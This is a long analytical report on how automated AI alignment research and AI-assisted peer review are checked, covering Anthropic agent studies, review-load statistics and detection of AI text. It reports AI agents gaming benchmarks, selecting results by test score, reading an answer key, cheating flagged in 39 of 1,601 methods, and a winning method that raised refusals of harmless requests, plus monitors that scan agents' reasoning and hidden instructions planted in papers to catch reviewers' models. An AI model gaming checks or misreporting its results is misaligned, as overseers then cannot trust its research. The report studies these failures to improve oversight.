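Several of the faults above would have been obvious to anyone who looked at the runs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much seeing the runs helps a judge detect faults. For each of four faults, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah built a set of 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, half with the fault and half without. The judge had to say whether the fault was present, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, the logs and the code.

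| Fault | Paper alone: found | Paper alone: false alarms | Full record: found | Full record: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and it had been told which fault to look for. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the full record. (The 2026 survey gives somewhat higher figures for this audit.) A current model or a patient expert might do much better with the full record, but a busy expert might not read it.

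The experiment also made the paper-only task harder than it needed to be. Some faults were rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by editing the code and logs of existing projects. They left the papers unchanged, so a judge who saw only the paper couldn't find these faults. When test data really leaks into training, the paper often contains a clue, because the scores are suspiciously good.

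Even the full-record results would be hard to use on a large batch. If 20 out of 100 projects had a fault, a judge with these rates would flag about 16 of the faulty projects and 24 of the sound ones. A person would have to check all 40, and three out of five warnings would be wrong.

Logs should expose selective reporting of the best results more directly than any other fault, and both systems were prone to it. Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of an experiment and swapped the test scores so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose that version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. These were 2025 systems running on models such as o3-mini, so the rates are out of date, but any agent that picks its results by test score will have the same problem.

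Later work with stronger agents supports the same conclusion. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 carry out whole computer science projects. Every agent's score fell when the review covered the underlying files as well as the paper.

In the 936-agent study, AI referees who read only the text spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness, so the editor could learn almost nothing from the objection. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Referees who only read the papers could not have known which of their major criticisms were right.

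During an outage, an AI editor at the agents' own journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes, including a program that was looking up the answer key. Some errors survived even with complete records. For example, agents plotted thousands of refused server requests as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. GPT-6 Astra made a very similar mistake at Epoch, and a human reviewer of automated alignment work could usefully check for this kind of error every time.

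The records needed to check AI-written research are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and execution logs that would let an outsider confirm where a number came from. *Beyond the Text* (2026) tried to audit 188 projects by automated research agents and had to exclude 92, of which 79 were missing the dataset or the trained model.

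## How automated alignment projects have been checked so far

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 had complete records, which many automated projects lack, but the second produced far more records than a person could read. In both studies, people set the goal. They checked the work mostly with scores in the first study, and mostly with scores and other AI models in the second.

### The weak-to-strong study

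In the first study, published in April, Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents try weak-to-strong training with a weak model's judgements of which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server that returned the performance gap recovered (where 1 means doing as well as with correct labels). They reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing and model use, or $22 an hour. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached at most 0.23.

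This comparison favours the agents. If the two authors worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, compared with the agents' 800. They tuned other people's methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from picking whatever happened to do well on that test.

Trying the methods in new settings is a better check, because it gave results that nobody could have predicted from the original scores. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where most existing methods got about 0.2. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original setting, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems. It gained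 half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly and don't think the result shows a fundamental limit.

Wen and colleagues took care to make their test hard to game. For example, they balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty in the coding questions, so that a model couldn't guess from difficulty alone. The agents still found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these, and when they patched the setup, the agents found others. Some of the shortcuts also worked on harder questions from the same field, because those questions had the same weakness. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

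People read some of the agents' methods. The researchers say that understanding and verifying these solutions took far less time than proposing them would have. This supports the view of Leike, one of the researchers, that judging work is easier than producing it. But it is only an impression, and they don't say how many mistakes they found this way. They also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

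### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same approach to ten common faults: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, jailbreaks (where a user tricks a model into breaking its safety rules), prompt injection (where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads) and reward hacking (where a model games a measure instead of doing what the user wants).

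For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly picked a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and posted the score where the others could see it. Altogether the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. The agents for one fault therefore cost at most $960 (5 × 48 × $4), excluding processors, and a human idea that took eight hours cost $1,200. The April study's figure of $22 an hour included processors, so it isn't directly comparable with the $4.

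The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Like the performance gap recovered, each benchmark's score was the share of a gap that the method closed, in this case the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores ∛(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 40%, and a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero. This keeps an agent from doing well by mastering one benchmark and ignoring the others, which matters because methods tuned to one benchmark hardly transfer. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%.

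### What the machines checked

Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, rationale, related work and data. The system froze this text before anyone saw a result and later posted it unchanged with the score. This stopped the agent from inventing a new rationale afterwards, which is one purpose of registering research plans in advance. But the papers made no numerical predictions, so they were a poor test of whether an agent understood its own method. Freezing them also did nothing to stop the agents from trying 150 methods and keeping the best.

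Next, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code to check that it didn't use benchmark data or learn from a stronger model's answers. Another monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the paper left out anything a reader would need to repeat the work. Any later change to the code cancelled the approval.

This is a sensible way to look for mistakes that a reader of the paper alone can't see. But Chen and colleagues don't report testing the monitors with planted violations, so we don't know their detection rate. Opus 4.8 also both wrote the code and approved it, so it may well overlook any kind of mistake it tends to make.

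The team also withheld one benchmark for each fault from the agents, storing the questions under an operating-system account they couldn't open. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on all ten held-out benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks differed more than others from the ones the agents had worked on. For prompt injection, the team used a different benchmark in which the model works with tools. For power seeking, it used unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising, which is an easier test. The methods chosen for further testing also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

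The capability test was much weaker. It used 700 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and a method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, the score usually had to drop by more than 11 to 13 percentage points for a method to fail. All ten reported methods passed, although instruction-following got worse with every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five. If these changes were pure noise, all ten would be drops about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). Some of the ten share an original model, so the real probability is higher, but the safety training probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

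Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic writes in its shorter summary, though, that the methods improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", so anyone who read only the summary would miss this limitation.

The team then ran automated behavioural audits with Petri, an open-source tool that scored each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. These audits are the most independent test in the main study because nobody had used them to choose the methods.

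For two of the faults, the team also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard.

| Method's place among those that passed | Deception: audit score | Prompt injection: audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| The winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the top-scoring method did no better than one from the middle of the leaderboard, and the one near the bottom made the model worse, even though its benchmark score was slightly above zero. Chen and colleagues don't know why the gains flatten. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or small models may have reached their limit, and with only four methods per fault, the flattening may not be real. A developer shouldn't assume from this evidence that the highest-scoring method is the safest.

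Finally, other Claude models reviewed the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 (2.4%). The team reported none of the flagged methods, and only one had reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true share could be higher, for instance nearly 5% if the scan found only half of the cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the scan caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

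Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran and judged the audits, and looked for cheating. A mistake they share could get through several of these checks, so it would be worth giving some of these tasks to another company's model. Litvak's results with different systems also suggest this.

### What people checked

People chose the ten faults, the benchmarks and the rules. Before accepting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses to check whether the official answers were right and whether the questions provoked the behaviour or just confused the model. A sample of this size will expose a badly broken benchmark but can easily miss a slightly faulty one. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, there would be a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) that a sample of 25 questions included none of them.

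The human work in this arrangement doesn't grow with the number of methods. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten faults, the team would have read roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items, which takes about a week at a minute each. Reading all 1,601 short papers at twenty minutes each would take one person more than thirteen weeks. The next batch of papers would take just as long to read, while the benchmarks can be reused.

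A mistake in a benchmark affects every method that the agents test on it. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. They later replaced this with a more modest statement about benchmarks specified in advance, which is an improvement because fallible humans chose the benchmarks. *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that somebody has to establish the reliability of human oversight, as with any other check. Nobody has measured how often people approve a bad safety benchmark after reading 50 items.

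A larger experiment shows how much can depend on a rule that people set in advance. For a week, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring result got 48 points, but it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did, which the team's rules prohibited. The best result that obeyed all the rules got 21.6. Without the rule on refusals, the winner would have been a less helpful model that looked better on nine of the ten safety measures. The team could make this rule because it knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, but it couldn't have made a rule against a side effect it hadn't thought of.

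### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 researchers who supplied human ideas had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the team then carried out. A second expert checked each of the 30 human ideas for technical soundness before the team accepted it, but experts did not individually review the agents' 1,601 methods.

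The researchers chose to work on seven of the faults. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. By then the five agents had probably scored about 20 methods, if they worked at a steady pace. The researchers had one attempt per idea and never saw a score. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability test and scored above zero. One benchmark that fails to improve is enough for a zero, though, and the researchers had no chance to find and fix the problem.

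Reporting the best of roughly 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. For example, with an invented standard deviation of three percentage points, it would be about eight points too high. Real methods differ in quality, so the actual bias is probably smaller.

Anthropic's summary makes the difference on deception look larger than it was, because it compares the agents' best methods with the average of six researchers' ideas. The agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while the researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. The best human idea did far better than that average, and Anthropic reports that Claude's best method performed 20% better than that idea.

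Those two ideas were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, using the model's own answers as the target. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true. So the agents may have won here mostly by testing and adjusting a familiar idea. The sycophancy results suggest the same thing, since 98% of the agents' methods there used one published technique.

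Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison. Their reading seems fair, although nobody in the study tested the refinement step.

It is less clear whether people also need to suggest research directions to the agents. In the April study, nine agents with different starting directions improved faster and finished with higher scores than nine without them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a human played in that research. This overlooks the work of designing the task and the score.

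In August, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. Giving five agents five different human ideas about jailbreaks didn't help either, because the agents converged again within about 20 methods. These results don't necessarily conflict with those from April. The April directions were deliberately vague, and Wen and colleagues found that a list of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude, worked much worse. The August agents also read the published literature first, so they had plenty of human ideas in every run.

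### Where there is nothing to measure

All of this work relies on existing benchmarks, half-hour experiments, and small models that can fail safely. Cotton-Barratt calls this kind of empirical research the most obvious fit for what AI can currently do. Chen and colleagues list several kinds of problem that such research leaves out.

Some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Agents then have no score to optimise, and a reviewer who saw ten improved scores would not know that an eleventh was missing. Other faults may appear only after a model has worked on something for days. Five agents that can score 150 methods in 48 hours would get only five results if each experiment took two days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could then improve more slowly than AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

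Some researchers suggest training one model to predict new faults from how a system was trained, and another to predict which experiments will work. They would also like a tool that turns a few examples of a new fault into a proper test. People could check the predictions about experiments by running some of those experiments, but a forecast that no new fault will appear is much harder to check.

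The study doesn't cover open-ended questions, on which human judgement may itself be flawed. frmsaul's practical example of something hard to quantify is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri audit score itself, so the audit wasn't an independent check. The team also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

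### Later projects and replications

In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) describe a small project of the same kind with a different company's models. They gave GPT 6.1 Sol a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its safety training removed, and asked it to make the model safe again without making it refuse harmless requests. The agent could test its work on 338 questions as often as it liked. Another 337 questions stayed hidden until it had chosen a final version.

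On the hidden questions, the number of judgements that found harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to 1, fewer than the 26 for Google's official version. But refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 out of 348, or 7.2%, which exceeded the limit of five percentage points that Skye and Eam had set. The agent had chosen a version that met the limit on the questions it could see, and the violation appeared only on the hidden ones.

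The model broke the limit by the equivalent of only two or three questions, which could be bad luck. The 348 judgements cover just 116 harmless questions, because GPT-6 Luna graded every answer three times. The hidden questions also came from the same two public collections as the visible ones, which makes this an easier test than a new benchmark. Skye and Eam recommend adding new kinds of scenario, tests on other models, and review by both people and AI.

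As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of either Anthropic study, although the code for both is public. Rerunning the August audits with another company's model as auditor and judge would be a cheap first step. It would test whether the improvements depend on Claude's standard for what counts as safe.

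## The volume of research and the supply of reviewers

Anthropic's team could check most of its 1,601 methods by machine because each had a score. People still have to read conference papers, which have no such score, so conference records show what happens to review when research grows faster than the number of qualified reviewers.

### Submissions and reviewers

| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
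|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (papers reviewed) | 4,833 | 6,954 | 11,423 | 18,791 | 40,458 |
| ICML (submissions) | 6,538 | 9,653 | 12,107 | 24,661 | |
| NeurIPS (submissions) | 12,345 | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 | |

The ICLR counts come from Arbuzov and colleagues, and most of the others come from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). ICLR 2027 had 115% more papers to review than ICLR 2026, and reviewers read them in autumn 2026. The totals count some papers more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference.

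By early November 2026, the ICLR 2027 papers had received 125,048 reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues assume three hours per review and 2,000 hours per working year, so the first round alone would take 188 working years. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), by the same team, uses two hours per review and estimates that NeurIPS 2026 took about 184,000 hours, or 92 working years. At two hours per review, ICLR would take 125 working years. These are rough estimates because neither conference measured how long its reviewers spent.

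According to Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers and 76,159 authors, or fewer than one reviewer for every four authors. If each paper received three reviews, each reviewer would have to write about four reviews.

The supply of senior people is growing even more slowly. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles submissions for the main conferences on language technology, received 10,518 papers in its January 2026 cycle and 17,087 in May, 62% more. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) reports that the number of qualified reviewers rose by 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636, and the number of area chairs by only nine. Each area chair therefore had an average of twelve papers, up from seven. Some of this could be seasonal, but the organisers also complain that the number of qualified reviewers isn't increasing in proportion to submissions.

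Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, have the same problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest, received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators, whose checks are much more limited than peer review.

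### More papers, and more papers written by AI

Some of this growth would have happened without AI authors, because more people now do AI research. Contaldi (2026) tried to separate the two causes using only arXiv's submission counts and author lists, without AI-text detection software.

Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of papers in arXiv's main AI category grew by 47% a year. The number with no computer science listing grew by 8% a year, close to arXiv's historical rate, even though chatbots were already popular. Agents that could work on their own for long periods came out in late 2025. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number of papers outside computer science was 17% above its earlier trend, and the number of mathematics papers was 27% above its own, while the AI category stayed on trend.

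Contaldi concludes that AI research drove the earlier growth, and that the 2026 surge elsewhere looks like an effect of agents. The surge was largest in subjects where a researcher can do all the work at a desk. Single-author papers also became much more common, rising by 70% in mathematics within a year. But these figures don't show how many AI papers agents wrote, because a category already growing by 47% a year could contain a lot of agents' work without rising above its trend.

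The jump at ICLR is harder to explain. If submissions had followed their 2023 to 2025 trend, the 2027 conference would have received about 26,400 papers, but it received some 14,000 more. Over the first nine months of 2026, arXiv's AI category grew by only 43%. Resubmitted papers, or papers that authors hadn't posted to arXiv, may account for some of the difference. Arbuzov and colleagues mention AI writing tools as a common explanation, but they don't test it with their data.

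For Contaldi's own paper, an agent retrieved the data, ran the statistics, made the figures and drafted the text in under four hours, with about 60 interactions from the author. Three reviews at three hours each would take more than twice as long. In Leike's NeurIPS example, by contrast, writing a paper took far longer than reviewing it. Judging research may still take less skill than producing it, but for papers like Contaldi's it no longer takes less human time.

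### What an AI-text detector can show

NeurIPS 2026 had a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new technical results. Authors could use AI in their research but had to write the paper themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers enforced this rule with Pangram's AI-text detector, which divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each passage contains AI-generated text. The paper's score is the share of passages where that probability is above 75%.

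NeurIPS found that 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) had an AI-detection score of 100%, compared with 8.2% in the previous year's track. A score of 100% means that the detector flagged every passage, not that AI wrote every word. When the organisers used passages of about 100 words, so that a little AI text was less likely to get a long passage flagged, only 2.2% of papers scored 100% and 12.7% scored at least 90%. The detector also missed more AI text with these shorter passages. None of ten papers that the organisers had generated with ChatGPT scored 100%, though all ten had done so with the longer passages.

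False accusations seem to be rare. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, had half or more of its passages flagged. In a test on ten passages, the detector never flagged text that AI had only proofread or lightly copy-edited, or text of which AI had written a fifth or less. The organisers rejected 178 submissions without review and asked those who had submitted another 123 for evidence, such as a version history, that they had done the thinking and checked the result.

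The detector was therefore good evidence that many authors had broken a rule about writing, but much weaker evidence about who did the research. An alignment study that an agent designed and ran could score zero if a person wrote it up, while a careful human experiment could score 100% if an AI wrote the report. These scores also wouldn't help a reviewer decide whether the results are right.

Position papers are also an unusual sample because they need no experiments and are easy to generate. In the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, which is closer to most alignment work, only 2.1% of a sample of 2026 submissions had the maximum score. But the share scoring at least 50% rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in a year, so AI help with writing is becoming normal there too.

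### How conferences and reviewers cope

Organisers have mostly responded by asking more people to review and settling for fewer reviews per paper. ICLR averaged between 3.8 and 4.1 reviews per paper each year from 2023 to 2026, but 3.09 in 2027. Returning to the 2026 average would take another 33,000 reviews, or about fifty years of full-time work.

Newly recruited reviewers may be less skilled than existing ones. In explaining its 2027 rules, ICLR notes that researchers just starting their careers may be unable to recognise common mistakes in experimental design or judge whether a finding is new. Mistakes in experimental design are often the most important ones in alignment papers. However, no study at these conferences has measured whether the share of errors that reviewers caught fell as their workload grew. Reviewers' first scores for the same paper agree less than they used to, but this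 is because the scores of different papers have moved closer together.

Some reviewers have AI write their reviews. Using its AI detector, Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-written, and Jayaram and colleagues expect that share to grow. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output (ICLR, 2025), so the estimate alone can't show how many broke the rules.

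The organisers of ICML 2026 got better evidence of concealed use by surveying reviewers anonymously. Among respondents who had reviewed under a complete ban on language models, 22.5% admitted using one. Others were allowed to use one to understand papers and polish their own text, and 36.5% of them admitted at least one forbidden use. Many blamed their workload or didn't know exactly what was allowed. These figures could be too low, since people may not admit to cheating, or unrepresentative, since only 1,486 people responded.

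The detector, Pangram, gives a higher figure for AI use, classifying only 52% of the reviews under the ban as human-written. But detectors often mistake a person's review for AI work when AI has only polished the wording, as happened frequently in a test on 50,156 reviews cited by Kim and colleagues. At the scale of a conference, even a low error rate would mean hundreds of false accusations. ICML also hid instructions in papers that would affect a model's output, and caught several hundred reviewers who had given a paper to a model against the rules.

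For alignment, the main danger of undisclosed AI reviews is that they make the checks less independent than they look. An editor with three reports may believe three experts have read a paper when two came from the same model, possibly the one that wrote the paper.

### Alignment's own forums

A lot of alignment research first appears on LessWrong, a discussion site with volunteer readers and no formal peer review. In 2025, the site introduced rules for AI-written text because it was receiving more and more of it. LessWrong banned AI text from first-time writers. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything and left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. The rules also suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words. For a 10,000-word report, that is three hours and twenty minutes, about as long as one careful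 review. It makes sense for the author to spend that time, since otherwise every reader has to.

LessWrong has since replaced most of these rules but kept the ones for autonomous agents. An agent needs a human collaborator who puts substantial thought into the post and vouches for it. It may post alone only if it has information that isn't widely known and that it believes would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

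Some readers objected that the rules would keep out good work. One argued that a long conversation with an AI can help good researchers who are slow or unconfident writers get important ideas "out of the drafts folder", and pointed to well-received posts that credited Claude with the writing. Another relies on Claude to turn their thoughts into ordinary prose. But the rules for established users arguably allowed both uses, and a newcomer with a good automated result could still write it up by hand. Enforcement may be a bigger problem. A commenter, apparently a moderator, wrote that AI-written submissions had become much harder to recognise within a month or two.

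Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly that, under arXiv's limits on submissions, human bandwidth determines how much science enters the record each month, rather than how much science people are doing. This is a real loss if agents' results are mostly sound, but posting more unread papers wouldn't make reviewers any faster. A better compromise might be to let agents' work into a clearly labelled archive and ask for a person's endorsement only when someone wants others to rely on it.

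### Reviewing 1,601 methods

The August study shows how badly ordinary peer review would fit an automated project. If each of its 1,601 methods had received three reviews of three hours, the total would be:

1,601 × 3 × 3 = 14,409 hours ≈ 7.2 working years

The 28 safety researchers who contributed ideas to the study could do this in about two and a half years if each spent four hours a week on it. At the $150 an hour the study paid them, their time would cost $2.2 million, compared with at most $9,600 for the agents' model use.

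Nobody would review every method, because most failed or did worse than the winner. Reviewing only the ten winners would take 90 hours. The amount of review a developer needs therefore depends on how many results it wants to use, and that number can stay small while the number of experiments grows rapidly. But this approach works only if a score can pick the right ten. For a theoretical argument or a prediction about future models, people would have to do at least some of the sorting.

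### Caps, compulsory reviewing and payment

Organisers can limit submissions, find more reviewers or spend less effort reviewing each paper. The estimates below come mostly from simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, which they calibrated to the two NeurIPS experiments with duplicate committees.

| Remedy | Estimated saving in reviewers' hours |
|---|---|
| At most 20 papers per author | close to none |
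| ICLR's limit on new authors | 4% |
| Only papers with a previously accepted author | 10% |
| At most two papers per lead author | 24% |
| Compulsory reviewing | none, but more reviewers |
| Payment | none, but perhaps more reviewers |
| Staged funnel | 43% |

ICLR 2027 allowed each author at most 20 papers, and at most one paper with no author qualified to review, and said it would reject excess papers at random. The 20-paper limit has little effect, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before. In a simulation, the other limit, which restricts new authors, blocks 3.6% of papers, and the blocked papers are about as good as the rest.

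That second finding may make ICLR's rule look worse than it is, because the model assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The papers the rule removes are therefore probably weaker on average. As ICLR acknowledges, the rule also gives newcomers a reason to offer nominal authorship to a qualified reviewer.

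A cap of two papers per lead author would save much more, but about 6% of the best papers (the top 3%) would never reach a reviewer. ArXiv has had a similar cap since October 2026, limiting each person to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, but Contaldi had predicted only a modest effect, because about two thirds of the growth in mathematics came from more people submitting. In September, less than a quarter of mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month.

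ArXiv also threatens to suspend authors for a year if they leave obvious signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). This should catch the most careless authors, but an agent that checks its references would easily pass even if its experiments were poor.

Caps on papers would do little to limit automated alignment research. The August study covered all 1,601 methods in one paper, and companies can do internal research without anyone's permission.

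Compulsory reviewing ties the number of reviewers to the number of papers. ICLR 2026 required every submission to have an author who had registered to review at least three papers, and anyone who was an author on three or more submissions had to review at least six. ICML threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who neglected their duties. Supply would keep up with demand if every paper had a different author who wrote three reviews, but one person can cover several papers, and some papers have no qualified author.

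The scheme also depends on papers taking human work to write. If each of the 1,601 methods had been a separate submission, each of the study's three authors would have had to write 1,601 reviews, which is 2.4 years of full-time work. People who are forced to review on a deadline may also be the most tempted to let an AI write the review.

Payment might make people more willing to review, but it doesn't make reviewing quicker. ICML gives free registration to the best quarter of its reviewers, and the new Alignment journal pays its reviewers. Paying reviewers $150 an hour for the first round of ICLR 2027 would have cost about $56 million, or $1,400 per paper. That is a lot for a conference but very little for a developer deciding whether to trust a safety method. In a small field, though, paying specialists to review mostly takes time from their other safety work.

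### Reading most papers briefly

Arbuzov and colleagues prefer to change how reviewers spend their time. In their staged funnel, an AI system first rejects the fifth of papers with the worst writing or basic reasoning errors. It then drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, which the paper's authors correct. One author of each submission serves as a reader and ranks sets of ten summaries from best to worst. Twenty readers rank each summary. Only the top 30% of submissions get three full reviews, which check whether the paper supports the claims in its summary.

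Per 1,000 submissions, sorting the summaries takes 1,600 hours and the full reviews take 1,800. Three full reviews of every paper would take 6,000 hours, so the funnel saves 43%. At NeurIPS 2026, it would have saved about 80,000 hours, or 40 working years. The saving shrinks to about 35% if we also count the half hour that authors spend on each summary. If each full review took three hours instead of two, the funnel would have needed 87 working years at ICLR 2027, compared with 188 for three full reviews of every paper.

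The simulated funnel also accepts 95.5% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and top 10% in quality, compared with 74% for ordinary review. But no conference has tried the whole design, and the model assumes that someone who spends six minutes on a summary judges a paper about as well as someone who reads all of it. If the short judgements are three times as noisy, the funnel still accepts 86% of those papers.

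Parts of the idea have worked elsewhere. AAAI reviews papers in two stages, and astronomers who apply to use the ALMA observatory rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings varied about as much as panel members' independent scores had. But these proposals are already short, so reviewers don't have to guess what a full paper contains.

The model again defines "quality" as whatever readers' judgements have in common, so it can't show whether the funnel catches errors. This could be a serious weakness for alignment research. If an agent gets an excellent result because test questions leaked, the summary will include the result but not the leak, and the paper will rank above papers with valid but modest results. Only the full reviews could then catch the leak, and at a leading conference, just one of 79 reviews by ordinary reviewers found a planted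 error.

A developer could reduce this risk by using the hours it saves to check the finalists' logs and code, and by fully reviewing a random sample of the papers that the funnel rejected. It would still need enough reviewers. At three hours per full review, putting 1,601 methods through the funnel would take about 6,900 hours, and agents' submissions don't add reviewers to share the work.

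## Trials of AI help in peer review

A developer without enough people to review its agents' papers will probably turn to AI for help. Several large conferences have already done so, some of them in randomised trials with thousands of reviewers. The trials measure whether people like what the AI writes, whether it changes scores and decisions, and whether it helps reviewers catch more real errors. Catching errors matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a safety result, but the conference trials provide the least evidence about it.

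### An AI review for every paper

The largest trial took place in late 2025 at AAAI, a general AI conference. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the system wrote all of them in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. It worked in stages:

1. The system converted each PDF into text with markup for formulas and tables, and passed both versions on to the later stages.
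2. Five stages looked in turn for weaknesses in the paper's story (how it defines its problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage could see what the earlier ones had found. In the evaluations and correctness stages, the model could run Python code to test the mathematics. In the significance stage, it could search the web for related work.
3. The system combined these findings into a draft review.
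4. It checked the draft for unsupported claims, missing details and inconsistencies with the paper, and then revised it.
5. Another AI critic checked the final text for problems such as revealing the authors' names, and people inspected its most serious warnings.

The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and it didn't replace any human reviewer. Because every paper got an AI review, AAAI had no control group and can't tell how its decisions would have differed without the AI.

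### Whether people like the reviews

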